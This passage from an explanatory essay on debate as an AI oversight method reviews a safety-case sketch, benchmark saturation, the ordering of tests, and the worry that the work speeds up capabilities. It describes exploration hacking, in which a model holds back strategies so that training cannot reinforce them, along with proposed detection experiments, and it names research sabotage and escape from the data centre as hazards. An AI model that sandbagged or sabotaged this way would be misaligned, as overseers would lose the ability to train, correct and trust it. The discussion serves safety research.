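| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that good play doesn't need unrealistic computing power; rewards that have stopped rising | No reliable way to tell whether the agent is holding back |
| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | Proofs about the protocol; trial debates that measure the judges' errors | No evidence yet that the arguments will be stable |
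| The error rate stays low during use | Continued debate training on the agent's answers and actions | Unsuitable where a few errors could do great harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, compared with the error rate | Subtle sabotage over a long period; coordination between runs |

Buhl and colleagues split each claim further until they reached something that a proof or an experiment could support. For example, good play leads to correct answers if a debate gives nearly the same answer as an impossibly large procedure that examines every argument and counterargument, and if that procedure is usually right. Mathematicians can try to prove the first condition. The second depends partly on human judges, so it needs experiments. Judges' random errors should average out during training, but errors that are always in the same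 direction will not. Researchers can measure such errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, although judges may make different mistakes on other subjects.

The sketch also lists facts that would defeat each piece of support. A dishonest debater might use one term with different meanings in different subclaims, as debaters did with "the iceberg" in 2019. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not prevent this.

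One of the largest gaps is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They also suggest building models that deliberately hold back, so that researchers can test methods for detecting this behavior.

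Work on citation, critique and persuasion does little to fill this gap. The safety case therefore changes what researchers should build first. A claim that everything depends on and that may well be false should be tested early, unless testing it would take a great deal of resources. Nobody knows what resources a full solution to exploration hacking would take, but researchers could begin with few by experimenting on small models that hold back.

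Later studies have tested parts of the list. Elasky and colleagues say their study tests one narrow prerequisite, that debate helps a weaker judge label checkable answers more accurately. Google DeepMind's training runs addressed two of the questions that Buhl and colleagues had left open: whether debate improves performance and whether training stabilizes. However, debaters that have stopped improving may not be playing as well as possible.

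The list also applies beyond prover-estimator debate, because the protocol that followed in 2026 still needs stable arguments, accurate judges and training that finds good play.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general. In industries such as aviation or nuclear power, engineers are supposed to use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers, according to the paper, mostly write theirs to justify a system that already exists. That is not quite fair to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote to plan research on a system nobody has built. The criticism about hazards is stronger, because the sketch works through research sabotage in detail but only names two other dangers, malicious code in the agent's output and the agent's escape from the data centre. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the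 whole argument is weak with current techniques.

### Testing too late

If researchers wait until every part is ready, the models may have become too good for the test. A trial of debate needs tasks that the proposer often gets wrong, so that the judge has errors to catch, and that have an answer key. As models improve, fewer tasks meet both conditions.

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they looked at were either saturated, meaning models already got nearly everything right, or had unreliable answer keys. For example, they dropped the original ARC-AGI puzzles but kept ARC-AGI-2, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the 120 puzzles. At that rate, a judge sees about 45 wrong answers. If the model had solved 97.5%, the judge would have seen only three, too few for a useful measurement.

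Saturation also makes a flawed answer key much more harmful. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model makes mistakes on 2% of the questions. About half of the model's answers marked wrong will then be right, and a judge that correctly approved them would appear to have been fooled. Keeping only the questions that a strong model gets "wrong" does not help, because this selects the mislabelled ones.

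According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues had the same trouble with the MATH problems. Limiting the model's reasoning made the problems harder again, but the experiment then tested a deliberately weakened model. Google DeepMind avoided this by using its own collection of harder problems. That collection is private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment with the same problems.

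Researchers can also keep a test difficult by using older models, hiding a text from the judge or inserting errors on purpose, as CriticGPT's trainers did. Each of these methods makes the test less like the situation that debate is meant for. An older model, for example, may not discover the tricks that a newer one would.

A given task is therefore useful for testing the whole protocol only for a limited period, which starts when models can play every role and ends when they make too few mistakes. For MATH, that period had nearly ended by the time anyone trained capable models in full debates. A team can prepare by writing and checking difficult questions, keeping them private, and running simple tests on each new model to see whether it can play the roles yet.

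A deadline like this also changes the best order of the work, because some tests have to run at the same time. Agnetis and colleagues show how badly the usual rule can then do. Suppose there are three tests and time for only two rounds, with at most two tests in each round. One test costs 1 and has a 99% chance of ending the project. The other two each have a 1% chance of ending it, but one is free and the other costs 100. A team that always picks the lowest ratio of cost to chance of ending the project runs the free test first and must then run the other two together, at an average total cost of about 100. If it starts with the test that has the 99% chance, the average is 2. A team short of time should not use up a round on a test just because it is free.

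### Could this work speed up dangerous AI?

In 2022, Filan raised a more basic objection in conversation with Irving. He said that research on these components is close to ordinary research on making AI systems more capable, so it might bring dangerous systems sooner. Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. Debate and similar methods are designed to get powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback, which a developer who doesn't care about safety would also want.

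His defence was that the work might still be worthwhile if it helps people keep up with what AI systems are doing and why. He divided the problem into getting models to explain themselves honestly at all and making those explanations work when the real reasons are too complicated for a person to review. He did not think solving only the first part would be enough, because a model might never tell a simple lie and still be unable to explain a conclusion it drew from a huge amount of data. He therefore felt forced into work that also increases capabilities, and said this was a trade-off he had chosen to make.

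This explains why somebody has to work on supervision eventually, but not whether any particular component helps supervision more than it helps capabilities, which Irving did not claim to have measured. The record on citation weakens both sides of the argument. If commercial models would have learned to quote well without GopherCite, then it probably did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to bring debate closer.

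A working oversight protocol could speed up AI progress more than any of its components. Elasky and colleagues point out that models have improved more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check automatically, such as designing experiments. If the protocol provided reliable rewards for those tasks, models would be safer to train on them, and would also get better at them. Building the components in a different order would not avoid this, because it results from the protocol working.

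The order affects how much a team adds to capabilities before it knows whether the protocol works. Training a stronger critic produces a more capable model even if debate turns out to be useless. Looking for flaws in the rules, or measuring how easily a judge can be fooled, mostly produces information. A team that worries about accelerating capabilities can count this against each component when ordering the work, which moves training stronger debaters later and keeps tests of the rules and the judge near the front.
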